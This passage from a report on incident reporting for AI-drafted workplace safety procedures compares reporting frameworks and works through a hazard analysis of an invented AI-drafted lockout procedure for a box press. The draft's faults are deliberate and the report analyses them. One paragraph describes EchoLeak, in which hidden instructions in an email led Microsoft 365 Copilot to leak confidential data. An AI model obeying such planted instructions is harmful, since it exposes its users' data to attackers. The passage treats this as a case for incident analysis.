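The most detailed proposal is for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks using tools such as web browsers and databases. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapted it from methods like HFACS, which trace a worker's mistake back through supervision to how the organisation runs. Their version has three groups of causes. The examples in the table's last column are hypothetical.

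| Group | What it covers | How it could lead to a missing air-bleeding step |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and feedback, learning methods, the developer's standing instructions, and the code that connects the model to users and tools | The software splits up the manual and never passes the page on compressed air to the model |
| Contextual factors | The task, the tools and the information available | The prompt doesn't mention the air cylinder |
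| Cognitive errors | Failures of observation, understanding, decision-making or action | The model receives the page on compressed air, but the draft doesn't reflect it |

An investigator using the Department of Energy's codes would record "Incomplete/situation not covered" for all three examples. The code is correct, but the company would need to change its software in the first case and its prompt in the second. In the third, it might need a better model or a check of the draft against the manual.

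These groups also fit the nuclear safety chapter drafted in Idaho. In Ezell and colleagues' categories, the tables the software couldn't read count as information in an inaccessible format, the turn limit as a limit on the task, and the search settings as scaffolding, their term for the connecting code.

Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive errors" only for flaws visible in what the system does, and don't assume that it has a human-like mind. The term could still mislead people into looking for distractions or bad habits in the model. They also accept that a cause can belong to more than one group, and suggest choosing the group that points to a useful correction. That is sensible for one investigation, but two investigators could code the same fault differently, and the paper doesn't include a trial with coders.

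#### What to report and what to keep

Ezell and colleagues want each report to give the exact model and system version, basic information about the tools, and settings such as the amount of randomness. It could also include excerpts, with sensitive details removed, from the activity log, which records all the system's inputs and outputs.

Developers and the organisations using their systems would keep the full logs, including prompts, retrieved documents and the model's written reasoning. In a case like the debarker's, if the reasoning listed electricity as the machine's only energy source, the investigator would have a likely explanation for the omission. Ezell and colleagues warn, however, that written reasoning doesn't always match the process that produced the answer. They also want developers to record what changed in each new version and to let investigators run the version involved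 in the incident.

Ezell and colleagues show why this matters with EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker obtain confidential data by sending an email containing hidden instructions. Researchers reported the flaw and Microsoft fixed it. From the public information, Ezell and colleagues could suggest causes in all three groups, but they couldn't tell whether Copilot had mistaken the hidden instructions for a user's request or had identified them and complied anyway.

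This framework would explain a faulty AI draft better than the other proposals, but it covers little of what happens after the draft is generated. A procedure hurts someone only after a person issues it and another person follows it. The logs would contain the original draft, but the edited version and its approval record would be in the company's own files. An investigator would still need management codes such as A4B2C06 to classify a poor review process.

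### The OECD's 29 fields

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, has a simpler format that anyone could use. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, describe 29 fields, seven of them mandatory:

- title
- description
- how the AI system relates to the incident
- information about the person submitting the report
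- supporting material
- severity
- type of harm

Its scope is broad enough to cover AI-written procedures. An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of AI directly or indirectly causes harm, such as an injury. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident, so the omission of a bleeding step from an AI-written procedure could qualify even if a mechanic noticed it in time.

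A report that fills in every required field could still leave out most of what an investigator needs. The system's name and version are optional, so an analyst with ten reports of the same omission might not be able to tell whether one model produced them all. There is no field for the prompt, the reviewer or the changes between the draft and the issued text. A careful reporter could describe the prompt under the optional "steps to reproduce the incident" and attach the procedure as supporting material.

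Some of the options fit AI-written safety documents. One of the listed AI tasks is "content generation", and one possible link between the AI and the incident is overreliance. Perset and colleagues give the example of a doctor who accepts a wrong treatment suggested by AI, which is much like a safety manager approving a draft without checking it. But the same option also covers intentional misuse, so a count of it would combine managers who approved a draft without checking it with people who used AI to cause harm, unless someone read the explanations.

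The gaps may come from how the OECD chose the fields. Perset and colleagues started with 88 possible fields from four sources: the OECD's classification of AI systems, its AI Incidents Monitor, its portal for product recalls, and the independent AI Incident Database. They kept ten that appeared in at least three of the sources and added 19 others. None of the four sources is a system for reporting workplace or aviation accidents, where poorly written procedures are a familiar problem.

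The OECD plans to use the format in its AI Incidents Monitor, which has so far collected incidents from news reports. A local newspaper might report a crushed hand at a sawmill, but it almost certainly wouldn't report the prompt used to write the safety procedure. Open submissions would help collect such details. Regulators that adopt the format can make more fields mandatory, so a workplace regulator could require the AI system's version without waiting for the OECD.

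### CSET's components and an investigative agency

*AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposes what a mandatory incident report should contain. It draws on reporting systems in transport, healthcare and cybersecurity. The proposed components include the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, the people and organisations affected, and the circumstances.

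These headings are deliberately general. A reporter could put the prompt under technical data and a rushed review under circumstances, but only if they knew that these details mattered. An employer who wrote "AI-generated procedure was incomplete" might reasonably think the form was finished.

CSET also recommends an independent agency to uncover information that people may not have when they file a report. Such an agency would probably help more than extra detail on the form. A worker can't supply a prompt that a manager typed six months earlier, but an investigator with the right powers could get it from the company. The agency would still have to choose its cases, and it might never reach the minor injuries and near misses that could expose a bad procedure before someone dies.

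### Article 73 of the EU AI Act

Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 73 Reporting of Serious Incidents*, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report a serious incident to the authorities of the country where it happened. Providers are the companies that develop these systems or have them developed. The report is due immediately after the provider establishes that the AI system caused the incident or probably did, and no later than 15 days after the provider, or in some cases the organisation using the system, becomes aware of the incident.

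The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists early warning of harmful patterns as one aim of the duty to report serious incidents. Such warnings would be useful if many companies received AI-written procedures with the same omission. However, the duty applies to high-risk systems, and it is unclear whether a language model that drafts procedures counts as one.

An AI tool that drafts workplace safety procedures probably isn't high-risk under European Union law in most cases. An AI system can be high-risk because it is used in an area such as critical infrastructure, employment or law enforcement, or because it is a safety component of certain regulated products. Writing workplace procedures isn't one of the listed areas, and a chatbot that writes a lockout procedure for a debarker isn't part of the debarker. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI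 Omnibus, excludes systems used only for non-safety aspects of user assistance or convenience from the definition of a safety component, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. A drafting tool built into a plant's safety system might therefore qualify, but an ordinary chatbot subscription would be much harder to fit into the definition.

#### When the duty applies

The dates are confusing because the AI Omnibus changed some of them just before the main part of the Act took effect. The *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, shows that the general application date stayed at 2 August 2026. The European Union postponed the main rules on high-risk systems, in Chapter III, to 2 December 2027 for the listed areas and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The law firm White & Case confirms in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending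 the AI Act* (2026) that the delay is limited to Chapter III. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, so it has formally applied since August 2026.

In practice, Article 73 may have little effect before December 2027, because the rules that define high-risk systems are in the postponed chapter. The amended law also exempts operators of high-risk systems already on the market when that chapter takes effect, unless the systems' designs change significantly afterwards. Public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030. An AI tool that a company bought this year could therefore remain outside Article 73 until its design changes significantly, although language models tend to change often.

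Machinery has separate rules. If AI controlled the debarker's emergency stop, for example, the reporting duty would come through the EU's machinery regulation. The Commission has to add requirements that reflect Article 73 and apply by 2 August 2028.

#### The reporting form

The European Commission published its draft guidance in September 2025 together with a reporting template. According to AI CERTs, which sells AI certifications, the template covers the system's identity, a timeline, the severity of the outcome and the steps taken to reduce the harm. In November 2025 the Commission still listed the final version of the guidance as in preparation. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected it to apply from 2 August 2026, but it isn't clear whether the Commission has issued it.

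None of the headings listed by AI CERTs covers a prompt or a review, and the form is for providers, who may never find out that a customer used their system to write a procedure, let alone that the procedure hurt someone.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act describes as having systemic risk, have a separate duty to report serious incidents. This duty could be more relevant to AI-written procedures because it applies whatever the customer uses the model for. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, records that the Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025. Ezell and colleagues quote a draft of the accompanying code of practice that would require companies to describe, as far as possible, the outputs that led to a serious incident. Those outputs could include the AI's faulty draft, but again only if the developer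 hears about the injury.

### Recording what people did afterwards

Another kind of record covers the response to an incident. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What Works?*, collected 9,705 news articles about AI incidents and used a language model to extract the actions people took. They found explicit actions in 6,893 of the articles (71%).

They began with a taxonomy from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that has four groups of measures: governance, technical security, operational processes, and transparency. Its developers had derived it from published frameworks. To cover what people did after real incidents, Popchanovska and colleagues added four more groups:

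- corrective and restrictive actions
- legal, regulatory and enforcement actions
- financial, economic and market controls
- avoidance and denial

The new categories account for 9,629 of the 23,994 labels in the dataset, or 40%. The paper describes this as a 67% increase in coverage, because 9,629 is 67% of the 14,365 labels that fit the original categories. The original taxonomy, built from published advice, therefore missed many of the actions people took after real incidents. Any list of document faults that nobody has tested on real AI drafts could have similar gaps.

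These figures count labels on articles, so an incident that many newspapers covered could carry more weight than one reported in a single article. They also don't show which responses worked, despite the paper's title. A company that withdrew all its AI-written procedures and one that reworded a single step could both appear under corrective action.

Still, the "avoidance and denial" category in Popchanovska and colleagues' taxonomy is useful for AI-written documents. West Midlands Police first told a parliamentary committee that the force didn't use AI, and including this response in the incident record would warn analysts not to rely on the first account. The taxonomy would work best as an addition to a form that records the fault itself, since none of its categories would identify a missing step, a prompt or a reviewer.

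### How the schemes compare

The table compares the four reporting schemes with the list derived from the cases. For CSET and Article 73 it uses only the main headings, so a detailed form might include more. "Assumed" means that the scheme takes AI involvement as given.

| Information needed | Ezell and colleagues | Perset and colleagues | Dixon and Frase | Article 73 draft template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
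| Whether AI drafted it | Assumed | Partly, through the AI's task and its link to the incident | Assumed | Assumed |
| System and version | Yes | Optional | Possibly, as technical data | System identity |
| Prompt and sources | Yes, with sensitive parts kept back | No separate field | Possibly, as technical data | Not named |
| Draft as generated and as issued | Generated draft only | Only as an attachment | Not named | Not named |
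| Who reviewed it | No | No | Possibly, as circumstances | Not named |
| Type of document fault | No, but detailed types of AI error | Only in the description | Not named | Not named |
| Where someone caught it | No | Partly, by separating hazards from incidents | Possibly, as circumstances | Possibly, in the timeline |
| Where else the text is in use | No | No | Not named | Not named |

The last row is the most worrying gap because it affects people who could still be protected. The OECD has a field for how widely an AI system is used, but a regulator can't use it to find which other machines have the same faulty procedure. Aviation and medicine face a similar problem when they recall a defective part or drug, and they need batch numbers to do it. A document number and a saved prompt could serve the same purpose for AI-written procedures.

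The first row shows a different problem, which is that an AI incident scheme receives a report only after someone suspects AI, while most injuries from a bad procedure will be recorded in ordinary workplace, hospital or aviation systems. OSHA's injury forms have no field for the procedure, so adding a field for AI would also require adding one to identify the procedure document. Before designing new fields, regulators should find out what other sector systems already collect about AI and how often people fill in those fields. Completed hospital reports often left out contributing factors, so a new AI field could easily be left blank too.

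### Reporters may not know who wrote the text

Most frontline workers in the TRADESAFE survey couldn't see how their employer produced its safety documents, which is a serious objection to asking about this on an injury form. Others may guess from the style, and a wrong guess could be worse than no answer.

Suppose workers report 1,000 faulty procedures, of which AI wrote 200. They correctly identify 60% of the AI-written ones but also attribute 10% of the 800 human-written ones to AI. They therefore label 200 procedures as AI-written, 120 correctly and 80 wrongly. The total happens to match the true number, but people wrote 40% of the procedures in that group, so a study that used it to learn how AI fails would include human errors.

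An "I don't know" option would reduce the guessing. It would be better for the company to record the document's origin when issuing it and print a document number on each page. The worker then only has to copy the number, and an investigator can look up the rest. This wouldn't help if a supervisor pasted text from a chatbot without telling anyone, as seems to have happened with the police report. In those cases, the only way to find out may be for an investigator to ask.

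### Longer forms may reduce reporting

Hospital administrators suspected that staff sometimes failed to report harm because they were short of time, and eight more questions would make each report take longer. The OECD made only seven of its fields mandatory, partly to simplify reporting. CSET's *AI Incident Collection* advises organisations to be clear about why they want each piece of data and to make the reporting system easy to use.

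A longer report form can be worth using even if it brings in fewer reports, provided that more of them explain the fault. Suppose a short form brings in 1,000 reports and 5% contain enough information to explain the fault, while a longer form brings in 800 and 30% do. The longer form gives 240 reports that explain the fault instead of 50. But the 200 lost reports might include the only warning about a rare hazard, which can matter more to a hazard analysis than a better explanation of a common fault.

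Most of this conflict goes away if different people fill in different fields. The worker gives the document number and describes what was wrong. The company adds the version, prompt and reviewer, ideally from an existing file. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which examines nine case studies of incident reporting in safety-critical industries, discusses mandatory reporting thresholds and voluntary channels. A regulator could combine the two by requiring the full set of fields for a serious injury and only the short form for a near miss. The paper also treats anonymity as a separate design choice. Anonymity matters to workers who fear punishment for departing from a procedure.

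### Logs may expose confidential data

A prompt for a safety document could contain an employee's medical details, a plant's security arrangements or a trade secret. Ezell and colleagues therefore propose putting redacted extracts in the report and giving investigators the full logs only when necessary. Version numbers, job titles and types of fault are much less sensitive, so confidentiality is a poor reason to leave them out.

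The harder problem is that the logs may no longer exist. When Ezell and colleagues checked in May 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some customers agreements under which they stored nothing. A lockout procedure can sit in a binder for years before someone first does the repair. Unless the developer learned of an incident within a month of the procedure being written, it would probably have deleted the prompt.

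The company that issues the procedure is therefore better placed to keep the record. When it approves a procedure, it could save the prompt, the source files, the original draft and the final version in one file. The incident report could then include only a digital fingerprint of that file, a short code calculated from its contents. If an investigator later asked for the file, the code would show whether anyone had changed it.

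Some companies will have a legal reason to refuse, because a saved draft might show that a manager deleted a warning the model had included. Ezell and colleagues say that uncertainty about liability can discourage organisations from documenting incidents at all. Protection from punishment, such as people get when they report to NASA's aviation system, could help with near misses, but regulators are unlikely to extend it to fatal incidents. For serious incidents, a legal duty to keep the records seems more realistic than relying on companies to volunteer them.

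## A worked hazard analysis of an AI-drafted lockout procedure

Better incident forms would help future investigators, but a company that has to approve an AI-written lockout procedure this week can use only existing records. A worked example can show how useful those records are. The rule and the accidents in the example are real, but the machine, the draft procedure, and their scores and counts are invented.

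### What the US rule requires

OSHA's *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)* (2019) gives the text of 29 CFR 1910.147, the American rule on lockout procedures. The rule covers servicing and maintenance, including clearing jams, on machines that could start unexpectedly or release stored energy. During normal production, it applies when a worker has to bypass a guard or reach into the area where the machine does its work. It exempts minor, routine jobs that have other effective protection.

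An employer can omit the written procedure only if the machine and the work on it meet eight conditions. For example, the machine must have a single energy source and no stored energy that could endanger anyone after shutdown. The South Carolina mill's debarker had six electrical sources and one pneumatic source, so it needed a written procedure. The table compares the sequence in the rule with NIOSH's description of the mill's procedure.

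| Stage | What the rule requires | The mill's procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | The worker knows the type and amount of energy, its hazards and how to control it | No specific locations for the six electrical disconnects |
| Shutdown and isolation | Turn the machine off, then operate every device that isolates it from energy | Breakers off, with a misleading location for the air valve |
| Locks | A lock or tag on each isolating device | A lock for the air valve but none for the breakers |
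| Stored energy | Release, disconnect or restrain it | No specific steps for bleeding or blocking the air |
| Verification | Check that the machine has no energy before starting work | No steps for checking the air |
| Release | Clear away tools, check that people are safe, remove the locks and tell affected workers before restarting | Not in NIOSH's account |

The mechanic had general lockout training. Coworkers estimated that he had been welding for about ten minutes, on a job that should have taken 30, when the rolls closed.

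Official documents can disagree about the order of the steps. NIOSH attached a sample checklist from an OSHA handbook for small businesses, which asks whether a procedure requires workers to release or block stored energy before locking out the equipment. The lockout rule has them do this after applying the locks, which is safer for compressed air because a tank can refill while its supply valve is open. A language model may have learned from both documents, so it could produce either order.

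The rule may also change. OSHA issued it in 1989 and planned to propose an update by November 2026, according to Safety+Health's *Trump administration issues latest regulatory agenda* (2026). The update would probably cover computer-based controls. Under the 2019 text, push buttons and selector switches don't count as devices that isolate energy, so a draft that relies on the stop button breaks the rule.

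### A box press and its AI draft

The example is an invented press in a packaging plant. An electric conveyor carries glued boxes under a 150 kg steel plate, which a compressed-air cylinder lowers onto each box and then lifts. Disconnect E4 cuts the electricity. Valve V7, behind the press, shuts off the press's air. An identical valve beside it, V8, controls the air to the next machine.

A tank between V7 and the cylinder keeps the pressure steady. After V7 closes, the tank stays full until someone opens a bleed valve, B7. The air also holds up the plate, so before opening B7, workers have to push a steel pin through the frame to support the plate.

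A safety manager asks an AI system for a procedure for clearing jams on a press with an electric conveyor and a pneumatic cylinder, but doesn't supply the manual. The draft has a note about recording the job on form LT-12, followed by eight steps:

1. Tell nearby workers that the press will be out of service.
2. Press the stop button and wait for the conveyor to stop.
3. Switch off the main disconnect, then fit your lock and tag.
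4. Close the main air valve, then fit your lock and tag.
5. Wait 30 seconds for the air pressure to fall.
6. Press the start button to confirm that the press is safe.
7. Clear the jam.
8. Remove tools, check that everyone is clear, remove your locks and tags, and restart the press.

The draft is better than the mill's procedure in some ways, because it requires locks on both supplies and deals with air pressure at the right point in the sequence. But step 5 does nothing on this press, because the tank can't empty while B7 is closed. Step 6 doesn't reveal the problem, because the start button has no effect with the electricity off, whether or not the tank is full. A worker could follow every step correctly and then reach under a plate that a leaking seal or a knocked control valve could bring down.

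### Applying the guide words

A HAZOP team would apply its guide words to each step of the draft and ask whether the text prevents each deviation.

| Step | Guide word | What could happen | Fault in the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Tell workers | Part of | Only the day shift knows about the job | No handover of locks at shift change |
| 2. Stop | Other than | A worker relies on the stop button for isolation | None, because step 3 cuts the power |
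| 3. Disconnect | Other than | A worker switches off another machine | The disconnect has no number |
| 4. Air valve | Other than | A worker locks V8 instead of V7 | The valve has no number or location |
| 5. Wait | No | The pressure doesn't fall | No step to open the bleed valve |
| 5. Wait | Before | The air escapes before anything supports the plate | No step to insert the pin |
| 6. Test | Part of | The test covers the electricity but not the air | No pressure reading |
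| 7. Clear the jam | More | Pressure builds up again through a leaking valve | No repeated or continuous check |
| 8. Restart | Before | The press starts before workers know the locks are off | No second warning |

The last two faults also break the rule. If stored energy could build up again, workers must keep verifying the isolation until the job is finished or the danger has gone. They must also tell affected workers after removing the locks and before starting the machine.

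The guide words help the team think of good questions, but the team has to know the machine to answer them. For example, "no" leads the team to ask what happens if the pressure doesn't fall, and to answer that, someone has to know that the press has a tank and that B7 empties it.

### Using old records to find missed faults

The team could next check the draft against the US Department of Energy's 16 codes for faults in written instructions. This can reveal problems that aren't tied to a single step. "Difficult to implement" would lead someone to check whether V7's handle has anywhere to attach a padlock. "Wrong revision used" would lead them to notice the missing document number, and "Facts wrong/requirements not correct" would lead them to check the form number, which should be LT-21. "Format deficiencies" fits step 8, which combines four actions.

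Accident reports add more specific questions. The debarker report suggests asking someone who has never used the press to find the air valve from the text alone. NIOSH also thinks procedures should explain how workers can get enough locks and keys. It found a problem with the repair itself, because the debarker's manufacturer advised against welding the teeth on site and recommended that its own representative replace the worn rolls. A HAZOP of the written steps could easily miss this because it would check how the job is done, not whether it should be done.

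There is some evidence that checking a hazard analysis against old records finds real gaps. In *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) compared two English hospital teams' FMEAs on the use of two antibiotics with their organisation's incident database. The database had 22 relevant incidents from three years, and the teams had identified the types of failure in 13 of them. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure. The sample is small and the database has its own gaps, but both teams would have found what they had missed by quickly searching it.

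The old codes don't prompt anyone to ask where the 30 seconds came from. The tests of AI drafts suggest also checking whether every number has a source and whether any details belong to a different machine. The 30-second figure has no source. It might suit a press that vents its own air, but here it makes the missing bleeding step harder to notice because the draft appears to have dealt with the pressure.

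### Scoring the faults

The FMEA table covers six of the faults. Each score runs from 1 to 5, where 5 is the worst. The occurrence score reflects how often AI drafts for machines like this contain the fault, and a high detection score means a reviewer is unlikely to notice it. The last column is an alternative to multiplying the scores.

| Fault | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product | Three-digit code |
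|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No step to bleed the tank | 5 | 4 | 4 | 80 | 544 |
| Test doesn't cover the air | 5 | 3 | 5 | 75 | 535 |
| No handover of locks at shift change | 4 | 4 | 3 | 48 | 443 |
| No step to insert the pin | 5 | 2 | 4 | 40 | 524 |
| Wrong form number | 2 | 5 | 4 | 40 | 254 |
| Air valve not identified | 5 | 3 | 2 | 30 | 532 |

The product ranks these faults wrongly. It makes a wrong form number as important as a missing pin, and more important than an instruction that could lead a worker to lock the wrong air valve. The wrong form number wastes a few minutes, but either of the other faults could kill someone.

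#### Why the product misleads

The scores rank the faults but don't measure how much worse one is than another. Multiplying the scores treats a severity of 4 as exactly twice as bad as a severity of 2, when the ranking shows only that it is worse.

Suppose the team relabels the worst severity as 10 instead of 5. Their judgment of each fault and the order of the severity levels stay the same, but the product rises from 40 to 80 for the missing pin and from 30 to 60 for the unidentified valve, so both now rank above the shift-change fault at 48. A ranking that depends on an arbitrary choice of labels isn't a sound basis for deciding what to fix.

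The traditional ten-point scale has the same problem. Wheeler (2011), in *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers*, points out that the scale's 1,000 combinations of scores give only 120 different products. A product of 360 outranks 86% of the combinations. A fault that makes driving dangerous without warning and a flaw in the car's fit and finish can both score 360. Each affects about one car in three, but the dangerous fault has a fairly good chance of being caught at the design stage and the cosmetic one has none.

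Adding one point to a score can also raise the product by very different amounts. In an example from Shebl and colleagues, two failures both have a product of 192, one from scores of 3, 8 and 8 and the other from 8, 3 and 8, with severity listed first. Adding one point to severity raises the first product by 64 and the second by 24.

#### Ranking by severity first

Wheeler suggests writing the scores side by side as a three-digit code, with severity first, then occurrence, then detection. Sorting the codes from highest to lowest puts the most severe faults at the top and uses the other scores only to break ties. For the press, the order becomes bleeding, the air test, the valve, the pin, the shift change and the form number. The unidentified valve moves from last place to third.

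This ranking also has a weakness, because even a very rare fault with the top severity outranks every less severe fault. A reader commenting on Wheeler's article compares a job at 1,000 feet with one at 10 feet. A fall from 1,000 feet would be worse, but if the higher job is well controlled and the lower one causes 60 incidents a month, the lower one probably needs more attention.

Other methods try to avoid both problems. According to Sensemore's *FMEA RPN calculator*, the AIAG and VDA handbook, from car industry bodies in the United States and Germany, replaces the product with a lookup table that combines all three ratings. Franceschini and Galetto (2001), in *A new approach for evaluation of risk priorities of failure modes*, rank failures from qualitative ratings without converting the ratings into numbers.

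For a written procedure, sorting by severity seems good enough. Adding a step takes little effort, so the company should correct all six faults regardless of their order. The ranking matters more for deciding what a reviewer with limited time should check first in the next draft.

### Combining old shares with new tests

The occurrence scores are the hardest to justify. The hospital teams in the study by Shebl and colleagues expected most of their failures to happen at least once a month, while staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them about once a year. Underreporting could explain some of this difference, but the example shows how much such estimates can vary. For AI drafts, the best evidence would come from generating some and checking them, supplemented by old records where the tests are small.

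Suppose 40% of the document faults in the old records are omissions, 30% are wrong values, 20% are steps in the wrong order and 10% are wrongly identified equipment. The company then finds 20 faults in a batch of AI drafts. It gives the old shares the same weight as ten observed faults, so it adds 4 omissions, 3 wrong values, 2 sequence faults and 1 equipment fault to the counts from the AI drafts.

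| Type of fault | Old share | Old share as 10 faults | Faults in AI drafts | Total | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 40% | 4 | 14 | 18 | 60% |
| Wrong value | 30% | 3 | 2 | 5 | 17% |
| Wrong sequence | 20% | 2 | 0 | 2 | 7% |
| Wrong equipment identity | 10% | 1 | 4 | 5 | 17% |

The new shares add up to 101% because of rounding. In general, if *h* is a fault's old share, *w* the weight of the old records, *n* the number of new faults of that type and *N* the number of all new faults, then

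new share = (*w* × *h* + *n*) / (*w* + *N*)

The tests alone would put the share of sequence faults at zero, which could lead a reviewer to stop looking for them. Including the old records raises it to 7%. The old records alone would have led the company to expect wrong values three times as often as wrongly identified equipment, but in the combined result the two are equally common.

The result depends on the weight given to the old records, which is a matter of judgement. If they counted as 100 faults instead of ten, omissions would make up 45% of the total and wrong values 27%. The weight should reflect how relevant the records are to AI drafts rather than the size of the archive, because its thousands of reports describe what human writers got wrong, and reporting bias affects the share of each fault type. Ten seems reasonable when the company has only 20 new faults, and the choice will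 hardly matter once it has 500.

### Why shares can't give a fault rate

The 60% figure is the share of faults that are omissions, so it doesn't measure how many drafts contain one. The company's 20 faults could have come from 25 drafts (0.8 faults per draft) or from 1,000 drafts (0.02 faults per draft). The shares would be the same in both cases, but the second system would produce one-fortieth as many faults per draft.

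Enforcement data have the same limit. Occupational Health & Safety's *Lockout/Tagout's Evidence Gap* (2026) counts 4,771 violations of the lockout rule in fiscal year 2025, including those found by states that run their own programmes. Of these, 1,491, or 31%, concerned energy-control procedures. The total leaves out every procedure that passed inspection, so 31% is not the share of American lockout procedures that are faulty. Many of the violations were also for missing proof that a suitable procedure existed or was up to date.

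Voluntary reports have the same limit in drug safety as in aviation. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance advises against using reporting rates to decide how common a side effect is.

To estimate a fault rate, the company has to check a random sample of its drafts against the actual machines, including the sound ones in the count. If six of 60 drafts lack a necessary step, the estimated rate is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5% to 20%.

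### What zero faults in 30 drafts can show

Suppose the company improves its prompt, checks 30 new drafts and finds that none of them omits a bleeding step. If the true rate of this fault is *p*, the chance of getting 30 good drafts in a row is

(1 − *p*)³⁰

If the failure rate were 5%, all 30 drafts would still be good 21% of the time, so 30 good drafts are weak evidence that the rate is below 5%. That chance falls to 5% when the failure rate is about 9.5%, so the company can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 10%. The "rule of three" gives nearly the same answer by dividing 3 by the number of drafts.

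A rate of 10% would mean about 20 faulty procedures if the company issued 200. To bring the upper limit down to 1%, it would have to check about 300 drafts and find no faults. It might also want more than 95% confidence for a fault that can kill someone. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends a formula that works at other confidence levels. At 99% confidence, the upper limit for 30 drafts is about 14%.

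These limits assume that reviewers notice every fault. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a study that reports no side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If the company's reviewers notice only half of the missing bleeding steps, the limit at 95% confidence doubles to about 19%. The limits also assume that the tested drafts resemble the ones the company will use. Thirty drafts for the same press reveal little about how the AI would handle a debarker, and a new model version would need its own test.

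Checking nearly all the documents gives a stronger result, as *Missing data as data* explains for reports in general. If the company will only ever issue 40 procedures and finds no faults in a random 30, it can be 95% confident that at most two of the other ten have faults, though with so few left it might as well check those too.

### Choosing the controls

For the press, the analysis leads to a new set of instructions in place of steps 4 to 6:

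1. Close valve V7, behind the press, and fit your lock and tag.
2. Push the steel pin through the frame to support the plate.
3. Open bleed valve B7 and leave it open.
4. Check that the cylinder's pressure gauge reads zero.
5. Press the start button and check that nothing moves.

Leaving B7 open stops the pressure from building up again if V7 leaks slightly. The company also has to correct the other faults, such as the form number and the missing second warning. It then needs controls that would catch faults in its other AI drafts.

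| Control | What it would catch | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with the rule and the manual | No bleeding step, no second warning | Changes to the machine since the manual |
| Walk-down at the machine | Unidentified valves, nowhere to attach a padlock, a raised plate | Hazards that nobody present recognises |
| Test for zero energy before each job | Air left in the tank, a lock on the wrong valve | A faulty gauge, a plate with no pin |
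| Supervised first use | Steps that workers misread or can't carry out | Problems that arise only in unusual jams |
| Document number and saved draft | Use of an old or regenerated version | Faults in the approved version |
| Annual inspection | Changes to the machine, habits that differ from the text | Faults that hurt someone before the inspection |

The walk-down should come first because most of the other checks depend on a correct list of energy sources. Someone who maintains the press should take the draft to it, trace each supply and touch every valve the text mentions. They should also ask how workers clear jams now. Human Reliability's *AI Agents and Human Performance*, a consultant's article, describes intensive-care nurses who sometimes gave urgent medication without a prescription when no doctor was available. The nurses were uncomfortable telling managers because they expected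 them to clamp down on the practice. Workers at the press may be just as uncomfortable mentioning any shortcuts of their own in front of a manager.

A test for zero energy protects workers even when earlier steps have failed. In March 2014, a compressor that had been locked out for maintenance was found to still hold some air pressure, according to a report circulated by Jefferson Lab (2014). On the press, the gauge would also reveal a lock on V8 instead of V7, because air would keep flowing into the tank and the reading wouldn't fall to zero. But the test can't replace the pin, because a worker who opens B7 without inserting the pin could bring down the plate.

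NIOSH recommends that the worker and supervisor both sign a checklist for each machine that includes a diagram of every disconnect. When the worker is doing the job for the first time, this also gives the supervisor a chance to correct any misunderstanding. The law already requires an annual inspection by someone other than the people using the procedure. But Occupational Health & Safety counted 920 violations of this requirement in fiscal year 2025, so a company shouldn't assume that the inspection happens.

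A lockout procedure can't protect a worker who doesn't follow it, even if it is written correctly. Occupational Health & Safety's *Washington Report Details Fatal Paper Mill Machine Accident* (2026) describes an operator who died in March 2024 while trying to clear a jam in a box-stacking machine. He had called supervisors four times in about 45 minutes because he didn't know how to clear it. He then went in without cutting the power, although he had been trained to lock out that machine. The employer hadn't consistently enforced its procedures, and three hazard assessments between 2016 and 2021 had recommended doors that would stop the machine when opened.

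An interlocked door on the press would protect workers from the conveyor, but the tank would still be full of air. The company could ask the manufacturer to add a clamp that grips the cylinder's rod whenever the door opens. The clamp would hold up the plate even if the worker forgot the pin or the next AI draft left it out.
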